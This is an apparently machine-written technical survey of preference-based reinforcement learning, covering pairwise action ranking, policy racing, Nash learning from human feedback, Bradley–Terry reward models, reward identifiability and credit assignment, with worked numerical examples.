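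Suppose there are three actions, and the classifiers predict that a beats b with probability 0.9, a beats c with probability 0.4, and b beats c with probability 0.8. If each prediction counts as one vote, a gets a vote against b, b gets one against c, and c gets one against a, so all three tie. *Weighted voting* splits each vote between the two actions according to the predicted probability. If f(i, j) is the predicted probability that i beats j, action i scores F(i) = Σ f(i, j), summed over all j ≠ i.

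| Action | Against a | Against b | Against c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| b | 0.1 | – | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| c | 0.6 | 0.2 | – | 0.8 |

The agent takes a, although c would probably beat it in a direct comparison.

Dividing these totals by the number of rivals gives Borda scores, so weighted voting is also sensitive to copies. Suppose c is full throttle and a designer adds two settings almost identical to it. Then a scores 0.9 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.1 and b scores 0.1 + 3 × 0.8 = 2.5, so the agent switches to b. How finely the designer divides the throttle can therefore change the agent's choice between two actions unrelated to the new settings.

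The weights also do not measure how much better one action is than another. If a is always very slightly better than b, a well-trained classifier will predict a probability close to 1.

### Why a ranking uses more of the data

Preference-based policy iteration adapts a method that Lagoudakis and Parr published in 2003, in which a classifier predicts only the best action. That method learns from a state only if one action is significantly better than every other. Suppose the maze robot faces a wall and can get round it equally well on either side. Neither turn is the single best action, so the older method discards the state, even though both turns are clearly better than driving forward. The ranking method records those two comparisons without extra roll-outs.

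Fürnkranz and colleagues measured the difference on two standard control problems. In one, a cart has to keep a pole upright for more than 100 seconds by pushing left, pushing right or doing nothing. In the other, called mountain car, a car has to leave a valley in fewer than 75 steps. They also divided the cart's pushes and the car's throttle into 5, 9 and 17 levels, since a single best action is harder to identify among many similar ones. They tried 75 combinations of settings, such as the number of sampled states and of roll-outs, and ran each ten times.

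The table gives the share of sampled states that produced any training data and the share of all possible comparisons that the average state provided.

| Task and number of actions | States used, best action only | States used, all comparisons | Comparisons, best action only | Comparisons, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole, 3 | 59% | 74% | 39% | 63% |
| Pole, 5 | 40% | 76% | 16% | 58% |
| Pole, 9 | 27% | 78% | 6% | 54% |
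| Car, 3 | 32% | 45% | 21% | 35% |
| Car, 5 | 23% | 51% | 9% | 31% |
| Car, 9 | 15% | 54% | 3% | 28% |

Nine actions form 36 pairs, so the average state in the pole task yielded about 20 comparisons instead of 2. As the number of actions grew, the highest success rate fell for the older method but stayed roughly constant for the ranking method. When the researchers trained the ranking algorithm only on comparisons involving a clear best action, its success rate fell too. The gain therefore came from the comparisons among lesser actions, and replacing the classifier with a ranker was not enough.

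The program made all of these comparisons itself. It had access to the reward for every step, averaged the returns of the roll-outs, and recorded a preference wherever two averages differed significantly. So the study shows that comparisons between mediocre actions are useful training data, but not that people can supply them, and a person might well struggle to tell neighbouring throttle levels apart.

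In a further test, the algorithm compared only two randomly chosen actions in each state, which yields fewer comparisons from the same number of simulated attempts (roll-outs). With five actions, ten roll-outs can cover every action in two states and yield up to 20 comparisons, or cover two actions in each of five states and yield at most 5. The algorithm therefore needed more roll-outs to reach the same success rate as when it compared all the actions. But the researchers saw no clear difference between the two methods when they used the same number of comparisons. This is encouraging for learning from people, whose answers are usually much harder to get than roll-outs.

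### Cancer treatment without a price on death

The second case study fits the purpose of the method better, because its outcomes have no natural common scale. Fürnkranz and colleagues took a simulation of chemotherapy from Zhao and colleagues, in which a patient receives a dose D between 0 and 1 every month for six months. The state consists of the tumour size Y and the toxicity X, which measures the harm that the drug does to the patient. With Y₀ and X₀ as the starting values, the monthly changes are

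ΔY = 0.15 · max(X, X₀) − 1.2 · (D − 0.5), as long as Y > 0,

ΔX = 0.1 · max(Y, Y₀) + 1.2 · (D − 0.5).

If tumour size and toxicity both start at 1, a full dose shrinks the tumour by 0.45 but raises toxicity by 0.7. A dose of 0.1 lowers toxicity by 0.38, but the tumour grows by 0.63. The death rate is exp(X + Y − 4), where X and Y are these two values, so the risk of dying in a month is about 13% when both are 1 and 63% when both are 2.

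To train an agent with ordinary reinforcement learning, Zhao and colleagues had to choose four thresholds and eight scores, including the −60 for a death, and they noted that these choices strongly influenced the results. Fürnkranz and colleagues replaced them with three rules for comparing two treatments:

- If one patient survives and the other dies, the survivor's treatment is better.
- If both die, the treatments are incomparable.
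- If both survive, a treatment is better if it does at least as well on both peak toxicity and final tumour size, and strictly better on one of them. If each does better on one, they are incomparable.

The agent could choose among four doses, 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. For each pair of doses in a state, the program compared ten pairs of roll-outs and recorded a preference if one dose won significantly more often. When all ten pairs have a winner, a dose needs eight or nine wins, depending on the version of the significance test.

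The researchers trained the policy on 1,000 simulated patients, then tested it on 200 new ones and compared it with the four constant doses and a policy that chose doses at random. Each constant dose gives a different compromise between tumour size and toxicity, and assigning patients to constant doses by lottery would give others. No such lottery could match the learned policy's combination of average tumour size and toxicity, but a lottery could outperform random dosing. The learned policy also had the lowest death rate, by a statistically significant margin.

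The learned policy beats simple dosing rules, but these are weak baselines. The researchers did not compare it with an agent trained on Zhao and colleagues' numerical reward, so the results don't show whether it beats a policy learned from a reward. As in the control problems, a program derived every preference from known numbers, here the simulated toxicity, tumour size and survival, and no doctor compared any treatments.

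Even without the figure of −60, the statistical test involves a judgement about how much a death should count, because it treats a death as one lost comparison. This probably does little harm in the simulation, where tumour size and toxicity determine the risk of death, so a dose that improves both will usually save lives as well. But if a drug killed one patient in a hundred through an allergic reaction, ten roll-outs would include no deaths about 90% of the time.

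When two doses are incomparable, the algorithm records nothing. The classifier for that pair still predicts a probability in every state by extrapolating from states where one dose did win. The agent therefore acts on a complete ranking that the evaluator never gave.

### Queries, resets and action sets

The method would take a lot of work if a person had to answer the queries. Four doses form six pairs, so a single state needs 60 comparisons at ten per pair. Even one state from each of the 1,000 training patients would require 60,000 answers, and the next round would need a new set.

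The agent must also be able to return to a chosen state and try a different action. This is easy in a simulator, and someone can carry a maze robot back to a junction, but nobody can return a real patient to the third month of treatment. Fürnkranz and colleagues ran into a related obstacle when they tried to learn from existing annotated chess games. Their algorithm learns from fresh roll-outs of its current policy, and these are unreliable in chess when the policy is weak.

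Ordinary reinforcement learning can use the Bellman equation to avoid many resets. The equation expresses the value of a state as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so learning about one state improves the agent's estimates for the states that lead to it. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a counterpart of this equation for preferences as the missing link. A preference such as "left is better than right here" gives the agent no quantity to pass back to an earlier state.

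Large action sets are also a problem. With 17 actions, the agent needs 136 classifiers. A robot arm with seven joints and three settings per joint has 3⁷ = 2,187 actions and would need almost 2.4 million classifiers. The agent can find the top action without consulting every classifier, but it has to store them all. Fürnkranz and colleagues advise against the pairwise scheme for very large action sets.

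### Racing whole policies

An agent that compares whole policies doesn't need to go back to chosen states or keep a short list of actions. Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2014), in a paper also titled *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, describe each policy by a list of numbers, such as the weights that turn sensor readings into a steering angle. An *evolution strategy* searches for good lists by generating a batch of candidates, keeping the best few, and using them to generate the next batch. Since it uses only the order of the candidates, comparisons can replace returns without making the search worse.

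The difficulty is to decide how many comparisons are enough. With too few, the search keeps the wrong candidates, and with too many it wastes the evaluator's time. A *racing algorithm* stops early wherever the result is already clear. It tracks the share of comparisons that one policy has won against another and puts a margin of error around it. By Hoeffding's inequality, after n independent comparisons the observed share lies within

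ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of the true probability, except with a probability of at most δ. For δ = 0.05, 100 comparisons give a margin of about 0.14, so 65 wins are enough to call a policy better than its opponent. With 20 comparisons the margin is 0.30, and 13 wins prove nothing. (A real race needs a smaller δ, because it checks many pairs many times.) Suppose the search wants to keep the best three of ten candidates. Once three others are reliably better than some candidate, the race discards it and spends no more comparisons on it.

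Policies can beat one another in a circle, so Busa-Fekete and colleagues rank them by the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals each one beats. They justify this rule with the *Smith set*, the smallest non-empty group in which every member beats every policy outside the group. If the set contains m of the K policies, each member beats at least the K − m outsiders. An outsider loses to all m members and cannot beat itself, so it beats at most K − m − 1 policies. The Copeland rule therefore ranks every member above every outsider. In the circle of X, Y and Z, all three belong to the Smith set.

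Wirth and colleagues conclude that the approach requires many comparisons because each new pair of policies needs fresh ones. Ten candidates form 45 pairs, so at 100 comparisons per pair, a batch takes 4,500 if no candidate drops out early. Racing also saves the fewest comparisons when the candidates are similar, which is likely towards the end of a search. For example, establishing that a policy wins 52% of the time takes about 4,600 comparisons for that pair alone.

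Busa-Fekete and colleagues also extend the von Neumann winner, the mixture of policies that no policy beats more than half the time, from a finite list of policies to a continuous range. Their proof requires some technical conditions, including that preferences depend only on the states visited, and does not give an efficient way to find the mixture.

### A game between policies

A learned preference model can reuse people's earlier answers to predict the result for pairs that nobody has compared. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) train such a model to improve language models, which write a response y to a prompt x. The preference model takes a prompt and two responses and predicts P(y ≻ y′ | x), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. They treat a whole response as a single action, so the agent never has to return to a state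 partway through a response. One neural network covers every pair, even though the number of possible responses is enormous.

The model also defines how often one policy beats another. P(π ≻ π′) is the average of P(y ≻ y′ | x) when π writes y and π′ writes y′. Munos and colleagues look for the policy

π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′),

which does as well as possible against its most dangerous opponent. This policy is a von Neumann winner. If both players in a game between policies choose it, neither can gain by changing, which makes the pair a *Nash equilibrium*. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, Wang and colleagues were the first to study this objective and showed how to reduce it to a game with numerical rewards.

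In a perfectly balanced circle of preferences, π* wins only half the time. Munos and colleagues therefore overstate the guarantee when they describe π* as consistently producing responses that people prefer to those of any other policy.

The main example has three possible responses and a population split into three groups with different preferences. One group (30% of the population) always prefers response 2 to response 1, another (35%) always prefers 1 to 3, and the last (35%) always prefers 3 to 2. Each group is indifferent about the other pairs. A reward model gives each response a single score, and response 1 scores slightly higher than the others, so a policy that maximises the score always gives response 1. The equilibrium policy gives responses 1 and 2 with probability 35% each and response 3 with probability 30%. If the first group grows to just over a third of the population, the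 reward-maximising policy switches entirely to response 2, while the equilibrium probabilities shift by only a few percentage points.

Munos and colleagues consider the equilibrium better aligned with the diversity of human preferences. That seems accurate for the population as a whole, but each person still receives a random response. Someone in the first group gets response 1 about a third of the time, even though they always prefer response 2. If the system could tell the groups apart, it would serve everyone better by answering each group differently.

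Reward and preference models can rank policies differently even if a single score per response predicts every comparison correctly. Suppose three responses score 10, 0 and −5, and a lead of five points wins more than 99% of comparisons. One policy gives the best response 40% of the time and the worst 60% of the time, for an average score of 1. Another always gives the middle response and scores 0. The first has the higher average, but the second wins about 60% of the comparisons. Munos and colleagues consider such cases a weakness of reward models. Whether they are right depends on whether the scores measure how strongly people prefer one response to another, since an evaluator may then reasonably favour the policy that loses more often.

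### Finding the equilibrium

An agent that trains only against its latest version can cycle without converging. In many algorithms for such games, only the average of all past policies converges to the equilibrium, so the agent would have to store a long series of large language models. In Nash-MD, an algorithm by Munos and colleagues, the current policy generates one response, and a mixture of the current and initial policies generates the other. The predicted probability that the first response wins is the reward for an ordinary reinforcement-learning update. Munos and colleagues prove that the latest policy itself converges, so the agent doesn't need to store earlier ones.

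The proof applies to policies that store a separate probability for every response, which no real language model does. It also concerns a modified game with the payoff

P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π, μ) + τ · KL(π′, μ),

where μ is the initial policy, KL measures how far a policy has moved away from it, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty ensures that there is exactly one equilibrium. It also weakens the guarantee, because a rival may now win more than half the time if it has moved further from μ. With τ = 0.01 and a KL that is larger by 5, the rival could win up to 55%.

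*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this solution with the *quantal response equilibrium*, a concept from economics in which players choose better options more often, but not every time. All the game-based algorithms it discusses for learning from human feedback are designed to find this equilibrium. They differ in how they find it, so a better algorithm would not change how much weight the solution gives to minorities or to strong preferences.

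Munos and colleagues tested their approach on summarising text and compared it with a policy trained on a reward model. They present the results as evidence that the approach is effective. However, another language model, PaLM 2 Large, judged the summaries, and people might have judged them differently.

In 2024, Gokul Swamy and colleagues proposed a simpler procedure called self-play preference optimisation. The agent makes several attempts with its current policy, a preference model or an evaluator compares them, and each attempt's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Out of four attempts, one that beats all the others receives 1, and one that beats a single other receives 1/3. Since both players in the game have the same options and payoffs, Swamy and colleagues proved that one agent playing against itself is enough to approach the von Neumann winner. In simulated control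 tasks, the method learned more efficiently than methods based on reward models, and it coped with circular and noisy preferences. Because the agent's attempts change as it learns, a human evaluator would have to make new comparisons throughout training, much as in policy racing.

A preference model removes that burden but can be wrong. Munos and colleagues suggest that optimising preferences directly might avoid reward hacking. Doing so removes the single score that an agent could inflate, but the agent still trains on predictions. If the model wrongly favours long summaries over short ones, for instance, a policy that writes long summaries will win the game even though people don't prefer them.

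## Utility functions fitted to comparisons

Policy racing and game-based training evaluate a behaviour by how often it beats others. Most methods instead fit a utility function to the evaluator's answers, although the evaluator gives no numerical scores.

A fitted utility can score new trajectories without further queries, and each refit can use all the earlier answers, whereas policy iteration and racing keep needing new comparisons. If the utility scores single steps, it can also serve as the reward in the Bellman equation, which preference-based policy iteration lacked, and ordinary reinforcement learning can then maximise it.

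### From scores to probabilities

Evaluators sometimes contradict themselves, so a method needs a rule that links scores to the probability of each answer. The usual rule is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It follows from one assumption, that odds multiply. If the odds that an evaluator prefers A to B are 3 to 1, and the odds for B over C are 2 to 1, then the odds for A over C must be 6 to 1.

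To turn this into scores, pick any option as a reference and let u(i) be the logarithm of the odds that the evaluator prefers i to it. Since odds multiply, their logarithms add, and the log-odds of i over j are u(i) − u(j). Solving for the probability gives

P(i ≻ j) = exp(u(i)) / (exp(u(i)) + exp(u(j))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(i) − u(j)))).

Only the difference between the scores matters, much as the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applies the formula to segments, with u as the sum of the reward model's scores over a segment's steps. This assumes that people judge a segment by such a sum.

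Suppose the scores in one segment add up to 2 and those in another add up to 1. The model then predicts that the evaluator will prefer the first segment with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.731.

Training adjusts the scores to make the evaluator's actual answers as probable as possible. It does so by minimising the *cross-entropy loss*,

loss = −Σ [μ₁ · ln P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) + μ₂ · ln P(σ₂ ≻ σ₁)],

where the sum runs over all answers, and μ₁ = 1 and μ₂ = 0 if the evaluator chose segment σ₁. In the example, the loss is −ln 0.731 = 0.313 if the evaluator agrees with the prediction and −ln 0.269 = 1.313 if not. An answer that agrees pushes the two totals apart with a force of 0.269, and one that disagrees pushes them together with a force of 0.731. These forces balance if the evaluator picks the first segment 73.1% of the time.

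In Christiano and colleagues' system, the evaluator can also call two segments equally good. Then μ₁ and μ₂ are both 1/2, and the loss is smallest when the segments' totals are equal. If the evaluator cannot compare the segments, the system drops the pair, but the reward model still ranks them, as the classifiers in preference-based policy iteration do.

The plain formula predicts that mistakes are very rare when the scores are far apart, about one in 22,000 comparisons for a gap of 10. But people sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assume a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random. The prediction in the example becomes 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.708. No prediction can exceed 0.95, so a single mistaken answer adds at most −ln 0.05, or about 3, to the loss.

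### What a contradictory answer costs

Other methods use different losses. Let d be the utility of the option the evaluator preferred minus the utility of the other option, so d is negative when the evaluator's answer contradicts the fitted utility.

- The *hinge* loss is max(0, 1 − d). It is zero once the preferred option leads by at least 1. Akrour and colleagues used it in their early work.
- The *probit* loss is −ln Φ(d / (√2 · σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It treats the evaluator as perceiving each utility with a normally distributed error of standard deviation σ.
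- The *sigmoid* loss is −ln(1 / (1 + exp(−m · d))), which is the Bradley–Terry loss with a factor m for the evaluator's reliability.

The table compares them for √2 · σ = 1 and m = 1.

| Lead d of the preferred option | Hinge | Probit | Sigmoid | Sigmoid with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| −1 | 2 | 1.84 | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| −5 | 6 | 15.07 | 5.01 | 2.88 |

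For large contradictions, the probit loss grows roughly with the square of d, so one careless answer can change the scores a lot. The hinge and sigmoid losses grow in proportion to d, and allowing for random answers makes the loss level off. A loss can also penalise every contradiction equally, but Wirth and colleagues note that this loss is hard to optimise, since small changes to the scores usually leave it unchanged.

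The losses also treat inconsistent answers differently. Suppose an evaluator answers the same query ten times and picks A over B nine times. The sigmoid loss is smallest when A's utility exceeds B's by ln 9 = 2.20, the probit loss when it does so by 1.28, and the hinge loss when it does so by 1. If the evaluator picks A only six times, the best difference falls to 0.41 for the sigmoid and 0.25 for the probit, but stays at 1 for the hinge. The best difference therefore depends on the size of the majority under the sigmoid and probit losses, but only on which option won the majority under the hinge loss.

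### Linear, kernel and neural utilities

In 2017, most methods assumed a utility that is linear in a list of features. Suppose the features of a maze attempt are the number of steps and the battery charge used, with weights of −0.1 and −0.4. An attempt with 12 steps and 5 units of charge scores −3.2, and one with 30 steps and 2 units scores −3.8. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts that the evaluator prefers the faster attempt with probability 0.65. With these weights, using one more unit of charge lowers the score as much as taking four more steps. Fitting the weights to comparisons can recover this trade-off even though the designer could not have stated it.

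Fitting these weights is easy because the hinge, probit and sigmoid losses are all convex in them, so any local minimum is also a global one. Jain and colleagues use an even simpler rule. After each answer, they subtract the rejected trajectory's features from the preferred one's and add a small multiple of the difference to the weights. Choosing the features is harder. If speed is good in an open corridor and bad beside the staircase, a linear utility can represent this only if it has a feature for speed near stairs.

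A *kernel* method scores a new case by its similarity to cases in earlier comparisons, so it can fit a nonlinear utility function. Kupcsik and colleagues used a Gaussian process, a kernel method that also estimates how uncertain each score is. If the agent needs a reward for every step, the kernel method has to score individual state–action pairs, and the trajectory's utility is the sum of those scores. A kernel applied to the whole trajectory gives only a total, which can't be divided into rewards for each step.

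Christiano and colleagues use a deep neural network, which can work from screen images without hand-made features. Wirth and colleagues say this greatly increases scale and expressiveness but requires many more comparisons. They also say that gradient methods apply because the network's utility is convex. However, neural networks are generally not convex, and gradient methods only need a slope to follow. Without convexity, two training runs on the same answers can end with different utilities.

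A flexible network can also fit the noise in a small set of answers. To limit this, Christiano and colleagues hold back about 37% of the answers and adjust a penalty on large network weights so that the loss on the held-back answers is between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

### What the answers leave open

Adding a constant c to the reward of every step raises the total of a 25-step segment by 25c. If both segments in a query have 25 steps, the difference between their totals stays the same, and so does every predicted probability. Such comparisons cannot determine c, however many are collected. Christiano and colleagues therefore shift the rewards to an average of zero, a convention unrelated to the task.

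The constant can matter a great deal when attempts vary in length. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a grid in which the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal. Adding 2 to every step turns the loss into a gain of 1. In a maze with a limit of 100 steps, a robot that leaves after 12 steps originally scores −12, against −100 for one that never leaves. After the change, the scores are 12 and 100, so the best policy is to stay inside. Both rewards predict the same answers when people compare segments of equal length.

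Knox and colleagues found that without a correction, the standard model performed catastrophically in such grid worlds, with both human and synthetic answers. Christiano and colleagues had removed variable-length episodes from their tasks. When a simulated robot fell over, for example, the attempt continued with a penalty instead of ending. They said they did this because an early ending gives the agent a hint about the task, but Knox and colleagues suspect that the undetermined constant helps explain why fixed-length episodes became common.

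The scale of the scores depends entirely on the assumed noise. In the sigmoid loss, doubling every score and halving m changes no prediction. With m set to 1, a score difference of 1 only means that the evaluator prefers the higher-scoring option 73% of the time.

If the evaluator never errs and the utility already orders every pair correctly, scaling up its scores always lowers the sigmoid loss. A lead of 1 for the preferred option gives a loss of 0.313, a lead of 2 gives 0.127, and a lead of 10 gives 0.00005. The loss has no minimum, so the scores keep growing until a penalty on large weights or the end of training stops them. The hinge loss reaches zero at a lead of 1, but that threshold is also a design choice.

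Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number does not change which policy is best, but the scale matters if training includes another term, such as a penalty for moving away from an initial policy, because larger rewards make that penalty relatively weaker.

A reward function is *partially identifiable* if several different ones would fit even unlimited data equally well. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat each source of data as a function f from reward functions to data. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ are indistinguishable if f(R₁) = f(R₂). This is harmless for a purpose g, such as finding the best policies, if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). Their theorems establish what unlimited comparisons leave undetermined:

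| Options compared | Evaluator's errors | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Segments of any length | Bradley–Terry, known m | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Complete attempts | Bradley–Terry, known m | Potential shaping; rewards for unreachable steps |
| Segments of any length | None | Scale and rewards for impossible steps; in some tasks, everything except the order of step rewards and which are zero |
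| Lotteries over complete attempts | None | Potential shaping; scale; rewards for unreachable steps |

*Potential shaping* assigns every state a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a complete attempt, the added terms cancel except for the one from the starting state. For the two rows in the table, Φ must also be the same in every starting state. Potential shaping is a safe version of the bonus for approaching the exit, because a robot that steps back loses what it gained, and moving back and forth gains it nothing. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes the best policies.

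The top row includes comparisons between segments of different lengths, and even between one step and no steps. These comparisons determine the constant, so the row doesn't contradict Knox and colleagues. But a person might find them baffling, because it is unclear what it means for one second of driving to be better than nothing.

Noisy answers can therefore reveal more about a utility function than error-free ones. If an evaluator's errors follow the Bradley–Terry model, their frequency shows how much two options differ in utility, whereas error-free answers show only which is better. Skalse and colleagues consider the ambiguity of most data sources harmless for finding the best policy in a fixed environment. They make an exception for error-free comparisons, because knowing only the order of the options isn't enough to determine whether the maze robot should risk the staircase. They stress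 that the stronger results for noisy answers depend heavily on the exact form of the noise and on seeing every pair many times.

### Hesitation as a measure of strength

The fitted scores are based on the assumption that the more evenly an evaluator's answers split between two options, the closer those options are in value. Reinforcement learning then adds the scores over steps and averages them over chance outcomes, which would make no sense if the scores only ranked the options.

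There is decent evidence that people err more when options are close. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, reanalyses an experiment where 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was nearer to a target angle. The pooled answers followed the Bradley–Terry curve, with about 76% correct at the smallest gap and 97% at the largest. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close, and 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) cites a large psychological literature that links quick decisions to strong preferences, and reports that adding response times to the answers improved learning on image preferences.

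The strength of people's preferences also helps predict which option they prefer. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) points out that if someone strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B, we can infer that they prefer B to C. The method ranks comparisons by some sign of strength and trains the reward model to give stronger preferences larger score differences. On MultiPref, a collection of judgements about language-model responses, the sign was agreement among four annotators. The resulting model scored 3 percentage points higher on a separate benchmark than a plain Bradley–Terry model.

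A defender can add that an agent trading speed against battery charge needs an exchange rate, and that a rate inferred from many comparisons is probably better than one a designer made up. In a task without chance, the premise hardly matters, because the order of complete attempts is enough.

The first objection is that comparisons provide little evidence about the strength of a preference. Kaufmann and colleagues note that large datasets usually contain each pair only once, so there is no record of how often an evaluator would change their mind. The reward model has to infer strength from answers about similar pairs, and which pairs count as similar depends partly on the model. In the experiment with the bars, a single answer carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer.

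Hesitation can also have other causes. Suppose one of two treatments has a dangerous interaction that appears only deep in the patient's notes. Doctors in a hurry may split evenly between the treatments, and a Bradley–Terry fit will make them equally good. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are "hard because close" from those that are "hard because hidden", and writes the log-odds of an answer as

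η + β · Δ,

where Δ is the difference in value that the evaluator would see after full consideration, β is the attention that the comparison receives, and η is a habit such as favouring the longer text. A large difference with little attention produces the same answers as a small difference with a lot of attention. More answers of the same kind cannot separate the two.

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. In one version of Xing's example, the true values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. Evaluators prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. The last rate is higher because only C's flaws relative to B are easy to see. The majority prefers the better option in every pair. But if each pair appears equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit always ranks options by their average win rates, known as Borda scores. B's average is 64% and A's is 60%, so the fit gives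 B a score of 1.11 and A a score of 0.98, with C at 0.

It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Xing tested whether odds multiply in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two language models' replies. Among 32 models and 15,001 decisive votes, the departures from the rule were larger than chance would explain (p = 0.008), so no set of scores fits exactly. But the departures were small. They worsened the fit by about 0.003 bits per vote, and they were no longer clearly significant when ties counted as half a win. Since the votes pool many people and questions, the departures may come from disagreement between voters rather than uneven attention.

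The differences between people in the bars experiment were much larger. The steepness of the curve varied by a factor of six, so at the smallest gap the least sensitive participant would be right about 61% of the time and the most sensitive about 94%. A Bradley–Terry fit to each person's answers would make the utility difference for the same physical gap six times as large for the most sensitive participant as for the least. Response times would not necessarily correct this, since some people are slower than others. On MultiPref, Kaufmann and colleagues got poor results with response times, even after comparing each annotator only with themselves. They suggest that the annotators' extra questions may have made the timings less precise.

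Fitted utilities can be misleading when an evaluator's mistakes don't depend on how much the options differ in value. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C, but presses the wrong button in 10% of queries for every pair. With equal numbers of queries per pair, the Bradley–Terry fit puts B exactly halfway between A and C. An agent would then treat B as worth an even chance of A or C, even if C is a fall down the stairs that the evaluator would accept almost no risk of. Adding a 10% allowance for random answers would not fix this, because random answers are right half the time, so the allowance would cover only a 5% error rate. A 20% allowance would account for all the mistakes, but the scale of the utilities would again be undetermined.

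Even a perfect measure of preference strength would not show which risks an evaluator would accept. An evaluator might find the improvement from C to B as large as the improvement from B to A, and still refuse to trade B for an even chance of A or C. The scores would measure how much better one outcome is than another, but the agent would use them to decide which risks to take.

The usual checks on a reward model cannot settle the matter. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends testing the model's accuracy and calibration on held-out comparisons, along with the behaviour it leads to, instead of reading its raw score as an absolute utility. But two utilities that predict the same answers will do equally well on those comparisons, even if one of them is wrong about every risk. Kaufmann and colleagues propose measuring preference strength directly, by correlating the sizes of the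 true and predicted utility differences. This works in simulations, where the experimenter defines the true utility, but real datasets generally don't contain true utilities.

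## Which steps of a behaviour earned the preference

A utility function can fit every answer and still be wrong about single actions, because each answer covers a whole segment while the agent has to choose one action at a time. Working out which actions led to the preference is called the credit-assignment problem. Suppose the maze robot scrapes a wall, turns left and reaches the exit, and the evaluator prefers this segment to one in which the robot stands still. The answer doesn't show that the scrape was a mistake.

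A reward model predicts which behaviour a person will prefer by adding up the scores of each behaviour's steps and comparing the totals. Scores of −2, 1 and 5 for the scrape, the turn and the exit add up to 4, and so do 3, 1 and 0. Both sets lead to the same prediction, but the second rewards the robot for scraping walls. Comparisons that show the scrape without the exit can distinguish the two sets. Without such comparisons, the scores depend on accidents such as the network's initial weights.

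### Scores for attempts, states and steps

Wirth and colleagues distinguish three kinds of utility function, which leave the credit to different parties.

| What the utility scores | Who assigns the credit | Main assumption | Use in a new environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole trajectory | Nobody | The chosen features capture what matters | Only where the features still make sense |
| A state's long-term prospects | The evaluator | The evaluator can foresee what follows from a state | Difficult |
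| A single step | The algorithm | A step's worth depends only on the current state and action | Easy |

A utility for whole trajectories avoids the need to work out which steps earned the preference, since the agent can search for policies whose trajectories score well. But it gives the agent no reward for each step, so standard reinforcement learning has little to learn from.

If the utility scores a state's prospects, the agent takes the action that leads to the next state with the highest score. The scores are calculated for a particular way of continuing from each state, usually the best one. In a grid maze, moving the exit changes the prospects of every square.

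Single-step scores transfer more easily because a bump is equally bad wherever the exit is. However, they require the evaluator to judge each step using only the information in the agent's state. An evaluator who watches the robot enter the same dead end twice may object only to the second visit. If the robot's state doesn't record where it has been, no single-step score can capture this objection.

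Some algorithms use a rule to divide credit for a preference among the steps. In 2013, Wirth and Fürnkranz extended preference-based policy iteration to cases where two trajectories pass through the same states. Their algorithm estimates the probability that each choice in those states was responsible for the preference. A later version assumes that every step contributed equally to the outcome. This version needs fewer human comparisons, but its assumption is false for many tasks.

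Knowing what actions do can also help. Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald (2022) point out in *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* that a standard reward model scores each step independently, with no explicit information about the action's outcome. They trained the network to predict the next state as well, using every step the agent had taken, not just those in queries. On two simulated walking tasks, with a program answering 50 queries per task, the extra training raised agents' performance from 21% and 38% of that of an agent trained on the true reward to 66% and 83%. The network learns more from each answer because steps with similar outcomes tend to get similar scores. But one of the two versions they tried failed completely on two robot-arm tasks.

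### Sums and regret

Most reward models are trained on the assumption that people judge a segment by the sum of its step rewards. Suppose that every step in the maze has a reward of −1 and the robot starts ten steps from the exit. In one segment it drives three steps towards the exit, and in another it drives three steps away. Both segments sum to −3, so the model gives each an equal chance of being preferred. Knox and colleagues expect people to prefer the first, and propose that people judge segments by *regret*, which measures how far the robot's choices fall short of the best available.

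Let V*(s) be the return that an optimal policy would get from state s. In a task without chance, the regret of a segment σ is

regret(σ) = V*(start) − [sum of rewards in σ + V*(end)].

Ten steps from the exit, V* is −10. The first segment ends seven steps away, so its regret is −10 − (−3 − 7) = 0. The second ends 13 steps away, and its regret is −10 − (−3 − 13) = 6. Knox and colleagues keep the Bradley–Terry formula but replace the difference between sums with the difference between regrets:

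P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁)))).

The model now predicts that the evaluator will prefer the first segment with probability 0.998.

When outcomes depend on chance, the regret of a segment is the sum of V*(s) − Q*(s, a) over its steps. Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The difference Q*(s, a) − V*(s) is the action's *advantage*, which is zero for the best action and negative for any other. Luck doesn't affect this sum, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a poor choice even in a segment where the ticket wins.

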